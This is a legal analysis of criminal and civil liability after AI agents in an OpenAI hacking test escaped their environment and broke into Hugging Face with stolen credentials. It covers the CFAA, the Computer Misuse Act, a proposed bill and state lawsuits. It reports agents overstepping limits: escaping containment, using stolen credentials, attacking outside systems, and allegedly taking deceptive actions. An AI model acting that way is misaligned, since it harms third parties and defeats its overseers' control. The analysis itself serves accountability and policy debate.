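The nearest precedent is *United States v. Morris*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1991. It concerned the worm that Robert Tappan Morris released in November 1988 as a student at Cornell University. The worm entered computers by exploiting bugs in common software, by using links that let users of one machine log in to another without a password, and by guessing passwords.

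Morris wanted the worm to spread quietly and do no harm. It checked whether each computer was already running a copy and, if so, usually didn't install another. Administrators could have blocked the worm by making their computers always report a copy, so Morris made it copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check each computer. Copies piled up, and machines at universities, military sites and medical research centres slowed down or crashed. Morris tried to send instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late.

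At that time, the CFAA punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby caused a loss. Morris argued that the prosecution had to prove he meant to cause the loss. The court held that "intentionally" applied only to the access and upheld his conviction. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

Prosecutors could use part of the ruling in the Morris worm case. The court treated the worm's break-ins as Morris's own, although he had not picked the individual machines and could no longer stop the worm. His harmless motives were not a defence either. Cohen and colleagues cite the case because the worm did its damage without further direction from Morris.

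Morris's experiment was to release a worm he had written to enter computers he had no right to enter, whereas OpenAI's was to have models exploit programs it had set up for that purpose. His case would be a close parallel if he had released the worm on a sealed laboratory network and it had escaped by a method he had not programmed. A jury might still have convicted him, but it could not have relied on the appeals court's reasoning.

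Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a court allowed a car owner's civil claim under the CFAA to go ahead after Porsche's remote software update caused damage. The case raises the same difficulty, because Porsche meant to send the update but not to cause the damage.

*Amazon v. Perplexity* settles little about the Hugging Face intrusion, although it concerns an AI agent. Perplexity's browser, Comet, can enter a customer's Amazon account and shop for her. The customer has agreed to this and Amazon has not, so the companies dispute whose permission counts. In the Hugging Face intrusion, nobody could claim permission from anyone. Perplexity had also built Comet to enter such accounts, so its intention was never in doubt. A federal appeals court ruled in August 2026, but the appeal concerned a preliminary order in a civil case.

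### What prosecutors must be ready to prove

Justice Department policy creates another obstacle. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes its rule that prosecutors must be prepared to prove that, at the time of the conduct, the defendant "was aware of the facts that made the defendant's access unauthorized".

Nobody at OpenAI is known to have been aware of any access to Hugging Face at the time. The last recovered action dates from 13 July, and OpenAI's staff found the stolen credentials on 20 July. The department could change this policy without Congress, but a prosecutor would still find it hard to argue that the company intended a break-in it discovered a week afterwards.

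The answer could change if a company found out earlier. Suppose its staff discover that agents are inside another firm's systems and let them continue for a day because the test is expensive to restart. From then on, somebody knows about the intrusion and chooses not to stop it. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's engineers did this with Hugging Face, but a company with several unexplained alerts and an important release coming might be tempted to let its agents continue.

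### Ways to reach a person or company

A prosecutor who can't show that anyone ordered the intrusion might argue that OpenAI was reckless, which is the most natural description of what it may have done wrong. In the usual American definition, a reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. OpenAI had lowered its models' safeguards, and one of its teams had seen agents reach the internet in late May. The company could answer that it believed the test environment was isolated, which would make it careless rather than reckless. Even a prosecutor who proved recklessness would still need to prove intentional access.

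Courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court described it as believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation. A driver who suspects there are drugs in the boot and refuses to look is wilfully blind. OpenAI's staff failed to connect several warning signs, which is different from deliberately avoiding confirmation. A manager who ordered staff not to read the agents' logs for fear they would find a break-in would be at much greater risk of conviction.

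Federal law also punishes anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a crime if he did it himself. Lawyers often call this acting through an innocent agent, as when someone persuades an unsuspecting traveller to carry a suitcase of drugs. The doctrine works well against criminals who use AI, because the intermediary need not be guilty of anything and the statute doesn't say that a person must perform the act. It doesn't apply here, because nobody at OpenAI wilfully caused the intrusion.

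A court can treat a company as knowing everything its employees collectively know, even if no single employee knows all of it. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report a customer's repeated cash withdrawals of more than $10,000, each made by presenting several cheques at once. An appeals court approved an instruction that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew. Applied to OpenAI, this approach would combine the knowledge of the team that saw agents online in May, the responders who examined a suspicious test run in June and the staff who handled the outage in July. That might show that OpenAI knew its tests were leaking, but it would not show that the company knew about Hugging Face. Courts have also been reluctant to establish a company's intention by combining what different employees knew.

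Companies are also criminally liable for crimes that their employees commit in the course of their work, at least partly for the company's benefit, but this rule requires a guilty employee. A law-firm article on Mondaq, written before the 2026 incidents, gives the hypothetical example of a struggling hospital that tells an AI agent to maximise its income without breaking the law. After some months, the agent starts billing the government for more expensive treatment than patients received. If an employee did this, the employee would commit fraud and the hospital would be liable too, but when the agent does it, no human has knowingly done anything wrong.

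The article adds that an AI system's intentions would be too opaque for a court to examine. That worry has looked weaker since the summer, because OpenAI kept the July agents' written reasoning and outside researchers have read much of it. The prosecutor's main problem is that this reasoning came from software rather than a person.

### The argument in the autumn of 2026

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made the best-known case for treating the intrusion as a crime. He testified on 30 September at a hearing on rogue AI agents held by a Senate subcommittee under Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. Ohm invited senators to take any long report on the July events and replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". The result, he said, would read like an indictment that contained the defendant's own confession.

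This is the as-if-human test again, and it shows how serious the conduct was. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, had made the same comparison in the summer, according to The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*. But replacing the AI with a person supplies the guilty mind that is missing. An employee who used stolen credentials for days would have one, and the company would be responsible under the ordinary rule on employees.

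Ohm seems to have been aware of this. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that he told the same hearing that hacking laws could be hard to use because they require proof of intent, a standard written for human perpetrators. He saw some role for criminal law but put more weight on civil claims, and he urged Congress to make developers liable without proof of fault.

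Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, was blunter, telling Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". He also doubted that rewriting the act for AI would help, since such laws are meant to apply to any technology. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, did not expect a criminal case to succeed either. He said that a company would have to be at least reckless, which he described as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway. That is closer to the usual legal definition of knowledge than of recklessness, so Calo may have described a slightly stricter standard than recklessness requires. Even under a lower standard, the intention to access would still be missing.

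Other former officials disagreed about how far a prosecutor could go. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?*, Michael Zweiback, who once led the cyber section of the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, thought the Justice Department had statutes it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. The department would then have to decide whether to make an example of one. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, called it "a pretty big stretch" to claim that the companies had intended what happened.

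The officials in charge showed little interest in bringing a test case. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who created rogue models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act". He added that the government should not punish people who lawfully built something that a criminal then altered. Neither description fits the July incident, because no criminal built OpenAI's agents or took them over. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, took a broader position, promising to investigate anyone associated with AI who broke the criminal law.

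President Donald Trump had already told prosecutors to give AI hacking priority. Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June, covers anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". Cohen and colleagues wrote that companies might now face criminal exposure that had not existed a few months earlier. However, an executive order can tell prosecutors which existing crimes to pursue first but can't create new ones, and this one is written for cases in which somebody uses AI to break in.

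Each new incident makes it harder for AI companies to claim surprise. By late September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed that models had broken into other organisations or accessed their systems without permission. Independent researchers had also linked a May attack on RubyGems, a library of software packages, to a swarm of OpenAI agents, and OpenAI said it was investigating. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it had not known what its agents might do. He thought a repetition after a second, third or fourth incident would be "at a minimum knowing".

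Kajunju is right that ignorance of the general danger is no longer a good excuse. But liability under the CFAA depends on a particular access. Suppose each test run has a one in 10,000 chance of ending in a break-in and a company makes 50,000 runs. It should expect about five break-ins, and the chance of none is below 1 per cent. The company can be almost certain that some agent will break in somewhere, without knowing of any victim or meaning to enter anyone's systems.

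Criminal law rarely treats such statistical certainty as knowledge. *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), by the law professor Kenneth Simons, discusses a company that starts a huge construction project, nearly certain that some workers will die. The law doesn't treat the company as knowingly killing them if the risks are reasonable, though it can be guilty of a lesser offence if it skimps on safety. The law will probably treat repeated AI incidents the same way. They would probably make recklessness much easier to prove, but a company would have intended the break-ins only if it carried on because it wanted them.

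The focus on knowledge is awkward because an employee who watches an agent break in may have to answer for letting it continue, but when nobody is watching, nobody knows about the break-in. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, the president of METR, told the Senate hearing that agents work so fast and in such numbers that detailed human supervision is often impossible.

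### Britain's Computer Misuse Act

British law has much the same gap. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence if he makes a computer do something with intent to secure access to a program or data, and knows that the access is unauthorised. He need not have a particular computer in mind, which would help prosecutors pursue a criminal who lets an agent choose its own victims.

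Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) concluded that the intention required by section 1 appeared to be absent in the July intrusion. The London law firm asked whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can do serious cyber harm.

Elsewhere, the act does cover recklessness about impairing a computer (section 3) and about serious damage to things such as human welfare or the economy (section 3ZA, which Parliament added in 2015). Causing an act counts as doing it, so a person can commit either offence through an AI system. But both offences require an act that the defendant knows is unauthorised. They have the same structure as the American offence of recklessly causing damage, and they do not extend to a careless test for the same reason.

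The UK AI Security Institute's incident in late July could have raised this question in Britain. Someone might call the conditions of its test reckless, but nothing suggests that its staff knew of the unauthorised acts as they happened.

Under the UK's Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, an owner is guilty of an offence if her dog is dangerously out of control, even if she never wanted it to hurt anyone. An equivalent offence for AI would not require a theory of what the model intended, but it would have to define "dangerously out of control" for software and allow tests of what a model can do.

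### Is anyone responsible?

The legal gap might reflect a deeper gap in traditional ideas of responsibility. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that it is fair to hold someone responsible for a machine only if they have enough control over it, which requires knowing how it will behave. The maker of an ordinary machine has that control, but a machine that learns can change its behaviour in ways its maker cannot foresee. Matthias concluded that traditional ideas of responsibility leave nobody to blame for some of the harm such machines do, and that society must either stop using them or face the gap.

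People still choose to build and start these machines. A drunk driver may have no real control when he hits a cyclist, but he had control when he started drinking and kept his car keys. Fischer and Ravizza use the term *tracing* for basing responsibility on this kind of earlier control. The people who ran OpenAI's tests could not have predicted which company the agents would attack, but they could decide how strong the barriers were and what to do after agents got past them in May. They can fairly be blamed for those decisions if they were bad.

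Tracing covers only risks that someone could have foreseen at the earlier moment. Even when a risk was foreseeable, a developer who made a modest mistake may not deserve punishment in proportion to a catastrophe. The philosopher John Danaher argued in *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016) that people who suffer a serious wrong want to punish someone who deserves it. He worried that if no one did, the public would find a scapegoat or lose faith in the law.

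Daniel Tigard went further in *There is no techno-responsibility gap* (2021), arguing that people hold one another responsible in many ways, such as demanding an explanation or expecting someone to put things right, and that they can still do so when a machine does something unforeseen. That seems right about much of ordinary life, but imprisoning someone requires stronger justification than asking for an explanation or an apology.

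In July's case, moral blame looks easier to assign than criminal liability. There are plausible candidates for blame, and their choices are on record. But neither the CFAA nor the Computer Misuse Act makes a dangerously careless test of an AI system an offence in its own right, as legislators have done with drunk driving.

### Punishing the model, or binding it

Another proposal is to prosecute the AI system itself. In *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy described three ways to deal with a crime that an AI system carries out. A court could treat the system as an innocent instrument of a guilty person, hold its programmer or user liable for an offence that was a natural and probable consequence of their conduct, or convict the system directly. For a convicted system, he suggested counterparts to human punishments, such as deletion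 instead of execution and a period out of service instead of prison.

The July attack shows why punishing AI agents directly would be awkward. About 700 agents joined the attack, and most agents in the test ran on the same research model. At least one agent on the channel refused to take part. Deleting the shared model would "punish" any agents running on it that had refused, along with the rest. Every agent's run would also have ended by the time of a trial. Deleting a model also stops researchers from testing why it misbehaved, as METR found when OpenAI deactivated the research model.

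In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch carefully considered whether an AI system itself should be convicted of a crime. A conviction might express society's condemnation, give victims some recognition, and deter developers, who would not want to lose a valuable product. Abbott and Sarch thought these benefits could in principle answer many of the usual objections. But they concluded that smaller changes would be better, such as new offences for people who develop or use AI carelessly, together with wider civil liability. Like deleting the system, a fine causes the developer a loss, but a court can impose it without a theory of how a machine can be guilty.

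The law could also bind AI agents before they act. O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to build law-following AI, which could have legal duties without any rights. The refusals in July suggest that models can sometimes keep to such duties already, but far too rarely for anyone to rely on it.

Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* offers another reason to give AI systems real duties. Employers must pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, but only if the employee did something legally wrong. Extending that rule to AI requires either a duty that the agent itself can breach or the pretence that the agent was human, which may hide important differences between people and AI systems. The argument is about civil wrongs, but it is also relevant to Ohm's comparison. If Congress gave AI agents a duty not to hack, one could say that the July agents broke the law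 without replacing any words in the reports. Congress would still have to decide separately whether the developer was guilty of anything.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced a bill on 1 October 2026 that aims at the people behind the agents. As MeriTalk summarised it, the AI Agent Accountability Act would extend parts of the CFAA to two groups:

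- *Operators* would be liable if they knowingly ran an AI agent that recklessly caused damage or loss through hacking.
- *Developers* would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also ask courts to stop operators and developers from committing hacking offences.

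Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a prosecutor has to prove that someone meant to enter the victim's computer. The bill would instead require proof that a developer knew, or should have known, what its agent was capable of. The prosecutor would not have to show that anyone had heard of the victim before the break-in.

Before the announcement, Hawley described a plan that would let prosecutors charge companies that *know* their agents are capable of crime, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. A company could avoid liability under that standard by not testing its models for hacking ability. The words "had reason to know" remove the advantage of ignorance, but they bring the offence close to negligence, an unusually low standard for a serious crime.

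The standard for operators is less clear. To decide whether an agent "recklessly" caused damage, a court would have to either find that the agent had a state of mind or ask whether a human who behaved that way would have been reckless. Hawley has described the aim as making users liable when they deploy agents recklessly, which would have courts assess the person's recklessness, as they already know how to do.

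Had the bill been in force in July, OpenAI would have been both developer and operator. It could hardly have denied knowing that its models could hack, since it was measuring that ability. A trial would have been about its safeguards. OpenAI would have pointed to the isolated environment, and prosecutors would have replied that agents had already got out of it in May. A jury can decide whether those safeguards were adequate, which is a better question than whether OpenAI intended to steal from Hugging Face.

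American law does include crimes of negligence. In 1994 a worker digging beside a railway in Alaska ruptured an oil pipeline and polluted a river. His supervisor, Edward Hanousek, was off duty, but a jury convicted Hanousek under the Clean Water Act of negligently causing the spill, partly because the pipeline had been left without protection. His sentence included six months in prison, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 1999. The Mondaq article warns that punishing people who are not personally at fault raises constitutional problems, but an offence of failing to take reasonable precautions does require some fault.

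RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) objects that the bill would be like making car manufacturers pay when robbers use their cars to escape. The comparison fits cases where a criminal misuses a well-made agent, and the developer should have a defence in those cases. It doesn't fit what happened in July, when no criminal was misusing an agent. The word "reasonable" is a more serious worry, because the industry has few settled standards for containing AI agents. Keith's *Panel* (2026) reports that speakers at a congressional panel on 13 October also cautioned against assuming criminal intent on a developer's part whenever its agent breaks the law. The bill avoids this mistake by making the careless conduct itself an offence.

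### Where the bill and the investigations stand

The bill is unlikely to pass soon. The Senate hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. Several Republicans on the subcommittee put competition with China first, and Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. The bill was still a proposal when Dickinson Wright described it on 9 November. If it has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

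Prosecutors have not publicly tested the existing law either. The FBI had announced no investigation by late September, although it does not always disclose one. Mills (2026) reported in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* that nobody had filed criminal charges by 13 October. Hawley can use his inquiry to gather evidence and embarrass a company, but as a senator he cannot prosecute (Washington Examiner, *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face*).

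The court cases so far are civil. By 9 November a nonprofit group had sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, and Florida's attorney general had sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. CBS News reported that California's attorney general also sued OpenAI in November.

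## Civil responsibility of developers, deployers and testers

Someone who sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion usually doesn't have to prove that anyone at the company intended the break-in or knew about it as it happened. A company can be liable because it was careless, because it sold a defective product or, for a few very dangerous kinds of work, simply because it did the work. The claimant also only has to show that her account is more likely true than not, which is a lower standard of proof than in a criminal trial.

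When an AI agent leaves its test environment, the type of harm it causes makes a civil claim more likely to fail. Its victims mostly lose data, staff time and trust, and American courts are much less willing to award compensation for these losses than for physical injury or property damage caused by carelessness.

### Negligence

*Negligence* is harming someone else by failing to take reasonable care. A claimant must establish a duty of care, a breach of that duty, a foreseeable link between the breach and the harm, and a kind of loss that the law compensates.

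Duty is probably the easiest of these to establish. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause by a lack of ordinary care in managing their property, a rule broad enough to cover a company running agents on its own computers. In a close British parallel, *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders on a supervised trip to an island slipped away at night while their officers were asleep, took a yacht and damaged another one. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the second yacht's owner a duty of care. Nobody had told the boys to take a boat, but they were under the officers' control, and taking a boat was an obvious way off the island. Agents in a test are similarly under their developer's control, and if they get out, somebody else's network is the obvious place for them to go.

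OpenAI denies having a duty of care in a different group of cases. A ChatGPT user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, and the claimants say the company should have alerted the police to his conversations. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked a federal judge on 18 November to dismiss the 41 lawsuits, arguing partly that it had no duty to warn the police. Courts distinguish between harming someone and failing to protect them from a third party, but that distinction would not help OpenAI with the harm its own agents did in July.

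To assess breach, American courts sometimes use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Judge Learned Hand suggested that a defendant should take a precaution if its burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the loss *L*. Suppose a test has a 2 per cent chance of letting agents out, and an escape costs outsiders $20 million on average. The expected loss is 0.02 × $20 million = $400,000, so the developer should spend $100,000 on disconnecting the test machines from the internet, but need not accept a delay that costs $5 million. If agents have recently got out of the same environment, *P* might be 30 per cent. The expected loss would be $6 million, so reasonable care would include the delay. This is why the unauthorised internet access of late May matters so much to a negligence claim against OpenAI.

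Foreseeability concerns the general kind of harm, so a claimant need not show that anyone could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular. If a company runs enough tests to expect several break-ins, it has foreseen break-ins in the civil law sense, although criminal law rarely treats such statistical near-certainty as knowledge.

Showing a recoverable loss is harder. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court held that businesses near Los Angeles could not recover purely economic losses in negligence after a gas leak lasting almost four months drove thousands of people from their homes and the businesses lost customers. Hugging Face is better placed because the agents took control of its own machines, but it would still have to persuade a court that a compromised server is damaged property. A company that merely lost sales because Hugging Face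 was unavailable would be in much the same position as the businesses near the leak.

### What AB 316 rules out

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rule, AB 316, has been in force since 1 January 2026, and its wording covers developers, deployers and testers.

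If a driver leaves her keys in her car and a thief takes it and hits a cyclist, a court may decide that the thief's free choice breaks the link between the driver's carelessness and the injury. Without AB 316, a developer such as OpenAI might have made the same argument about its agents' choice to attack. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, describes AB 316 as preventing defendants from escaping liability in this way.

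Under AB 316, a defendant can still raise every other defence and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. OpenAI could not tell a California jury that the agents are to blame instead of the company, but it could argue that no reasonable developer would have expected agents to behave as they did. These two arguments rely on much the same facts, so lawyers will argue at length about which one a defendant is making. The act does not make anyone liable by itself, and the claimant still has to prove negligence or some other wrong.

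### Product liability

A manufacturer that puts a defective product on the market can be liable to people the product injures, however careful the manufacturer was. In California this protects bystanders as well as buyers. Once an injured person shows that a product's design caused her injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. That would help victims in AI cases, who have little evidence of their own because the developer holds the test records.

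A hospital might buy an AI agent to tidy its databases, and the agent might break into a supplier's server and corrupt the controls of a refrigeration plant. The supplier could then sue the developer over the agent's design and the hospital over how it used the agent. The July case fits product law badly because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not put on the market.

Courts also disagree about whether AI counts as a product. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a dynamic online service, not a static, tangible product, according to Infobae. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida took a middle course and let a product claim against the chatbot company Character Technologies proceed over defects in the app, but not over the ideas its chatbots expressed. That reasoning applies quite well to agents, since a break-in is an action rather than an expressed idea.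 National Law Review's *Rogue AI Agents Probed* adds that courts would have to decide what counts as a defect in a system designed to act autonomously.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Individuals can claim compensation under it for destroyed or corrupted data, except data they use professionally. Companies cannot claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position would get nothing.

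### Strict liability for dangerous activities

Under *strict liability*, a defendant pays for harm without proof of carelessness. In the classic case of *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst through old shafts and flooded his neighbour's mine. The English courts held the mill owner liable because he had brought onto his land something likely to do damage if it escaped.

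American courts now apply a similar rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with explosives. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use.

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who compared the agents with human employees, wants courts to treat the training and deployment of some advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe, so serious risk remains even after a developer takes every reasonable precaution. He also thinks negligence law is too narrow. A court can decide whether a company should have installed a particular alarm, but it is unlikely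 to decide that the company should have spent twice as much on safety research or should not have trained the model. A company that has to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to consider those options.

No company could pay for a catastrophe, so Weil also proposes adding punitive damages in smaller cases to reflect the larger disaster that the same conduct risked. Suppose agents do $10 million of damage, and the test that released them had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected loss from the disaster is $100 million, so the court would add roughly that amount to the $10 million, and more if most such risks never lead to a lawsuit. This would be a considerable change, because courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct.

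One objection is that the Restatement's rule covers physical harm, and July's intrusion injured nobody and broke no equipment. Another comes from *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), in which a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to impose strict liability because ordinary care would have prevented the leak, and negligence law already encourages ordinary care. The July escape looks similar, because OpenAI could have removed the unsolvable exercises and followed up the alerts. The case for treating its tests as dangerous even when run with care weakens the more careless OpenAI turns out to have been.

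Posner also explained when strict liability is useful, which helps Weil. If care can't prevent an accident, making the defendant pay encourages it to move the activity or do less of it. This reasoning would apply to a developer that couldn't contain its newest agents even with good engineering.

Developers test models for hacking ability partly to find out whether releasing them is safe. If they were strictly liable for testing but not for release, they might test less and learn how a model behaves only after customers start using it. Weil's proposal avoids this problem by covering deployment too. AI companies could still object that they receive only part of the benefit their models bring to society, so charging them for all the harm might discourage useful work. This objection is fair for AI in general but weaker for a test run with the usual safeguards off, because better containment would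 have cost little compared with training the model.

### California's case against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls it the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. It relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance rather than negligence. Both claims let the state act for the public without first finding a victim whose loss a court would compensate.

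The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice can be "fraudulent" under this law if it is likely to mislead the public, even unintentionally. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised robust monitoring and secure test environments while failing to follow its own internal policies. This part of the case concerns what people at OpenAI wrote and said, so it raises no question about AI autonomy.

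The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could take destructive and deceptive actions to complete a task, but removed their safeguards for testing anyway and put them in a flawed environment. It also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had got out. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI's technical report gives a slightly more complicated chronology, in which the two companies worked out the connection together.

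A *public nuisance* is an unreasonable interference with something a community or large number of people have a right to enjoy, such as clean air or a clear road. California argues that the risk to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state has used nuisance law against an industry before. In 2017 an appeals court largely upheld a judgment against former makers of lead paint that had promoted it for use in homes despite knowing its dangers.

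OpenAI could reply that each owner's right to keep intruders off a computer is private, and that many private rights don't add up to a public one. California's answer is stronger where agents disrupted something shared, and the complaint mentions attacks on databases of code that many applications use, on informational websites and on foreign government databases of health information. Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million nuisance judgment over opioids in 2021, partly because the manufacturer no longer controlled the drugs after selling them. OpenAI can't easily make that argument about agents running in its own tests.

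A nuisance claim also needs a danger for the court to remove, and the Hugging Face attack ended in July, so OpenAI's other incidents matter. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had made only 27 of these incidents public. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which could suggest 80 similar attacks. IBTimes UK points out that these are losses of control the company itself reported, and that nobody has separately confirmed 80 cyberattacks. Incidents after July can show a continuing danger, but only earlier ones can show that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. In June, for example, its models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites.

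California has asked the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also seeks restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, which is very little for OpenAI. But courts can count misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, based on about 240,000 violations. The claim about OpenAI's safety promises could cost it far more than the claim about the break-ins, though an order to change its testing might matter more to the company than either penalty.

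OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab" (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He pointed to the company's technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and new framework for identifying misbehaviour. Other companies' failures are evidence of how hard containment is, but they don't excuse OpenAI. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost barges in a storm that radios would have warned the crews about. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Hand still held the tugs' owner liable because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

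The investigation before the lawsuit shows that states have some power to demand a developer's records. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September without first having to establish probable cause of a crime. But the subpoena came 11 weeks after the attack ended, and the complaint alleges that the company responded with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. Pusateri said that OpenAI had engaged constructively and would continue to. A lawsuit gives the state stronger tools, because a judge can order the company to hand over documents and its staff to testify. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

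### Other lawsuits and the federal inquiry

Before California sued, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI on 29 September under the Unfair Competition Law. LASST was not a victim of the agents but, according to Lotz, argues that it had to divert work and resources to respond to the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar basis for suing in 2023, in a medical association's case against an insurer. LASST would still have to show that it diverted the resources for its own mission and not simply to prepare a lawsuit.

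LASST also accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer-access law, alleging that employees or officers caused the break-in with actual knowledge or wilful blindness. Nothing public shows that anyone at OpenAI deliberately avoided finding out about Hugging Face, so LASST's claim about unfair practices looks stronger. LASST wants a court order against further unauthorised access, which its founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes will change how the industry develops AI. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls the suit meritless.

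Florida's lawsuit predates the intrusion and is mostly about ChatGPT's users. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance among the claims the state made on 1 June. On 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, cited the summer's incidents when he asked for a temporary injunction. The injunction would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. It would also stop the company from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and from marketing it as safe.

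Uthmeier argues that he has to show only a substantial likelihood of winning, not irreparable harm, because Florida's consumer law expressly allows injunctions (WPTV, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*). He also cites Altman's own calls for government action, writing in the motion that OpenAI and others "have asked the government to tie them to the mast" (WLRN, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, 2026). But asking for general rules is different from consenting to one state's order against one company. The proposed halt is also hard to connect to a lawsuit about how OpenAI sells a chatbot to Floridians. OpenAI responded that it had already paused training of its most capable models.

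In October a bipartisan group of eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others, as Reuters reported. States other than California and Florida have so far mostly asked questions about the agents' break-ins. In August a coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In their letter, the states suggested that the company might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws.

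The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, as Keith (2026) reported in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. The agency took the first steps in its investigation before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, according to a source cited in The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. The FTC has not announced any violation.

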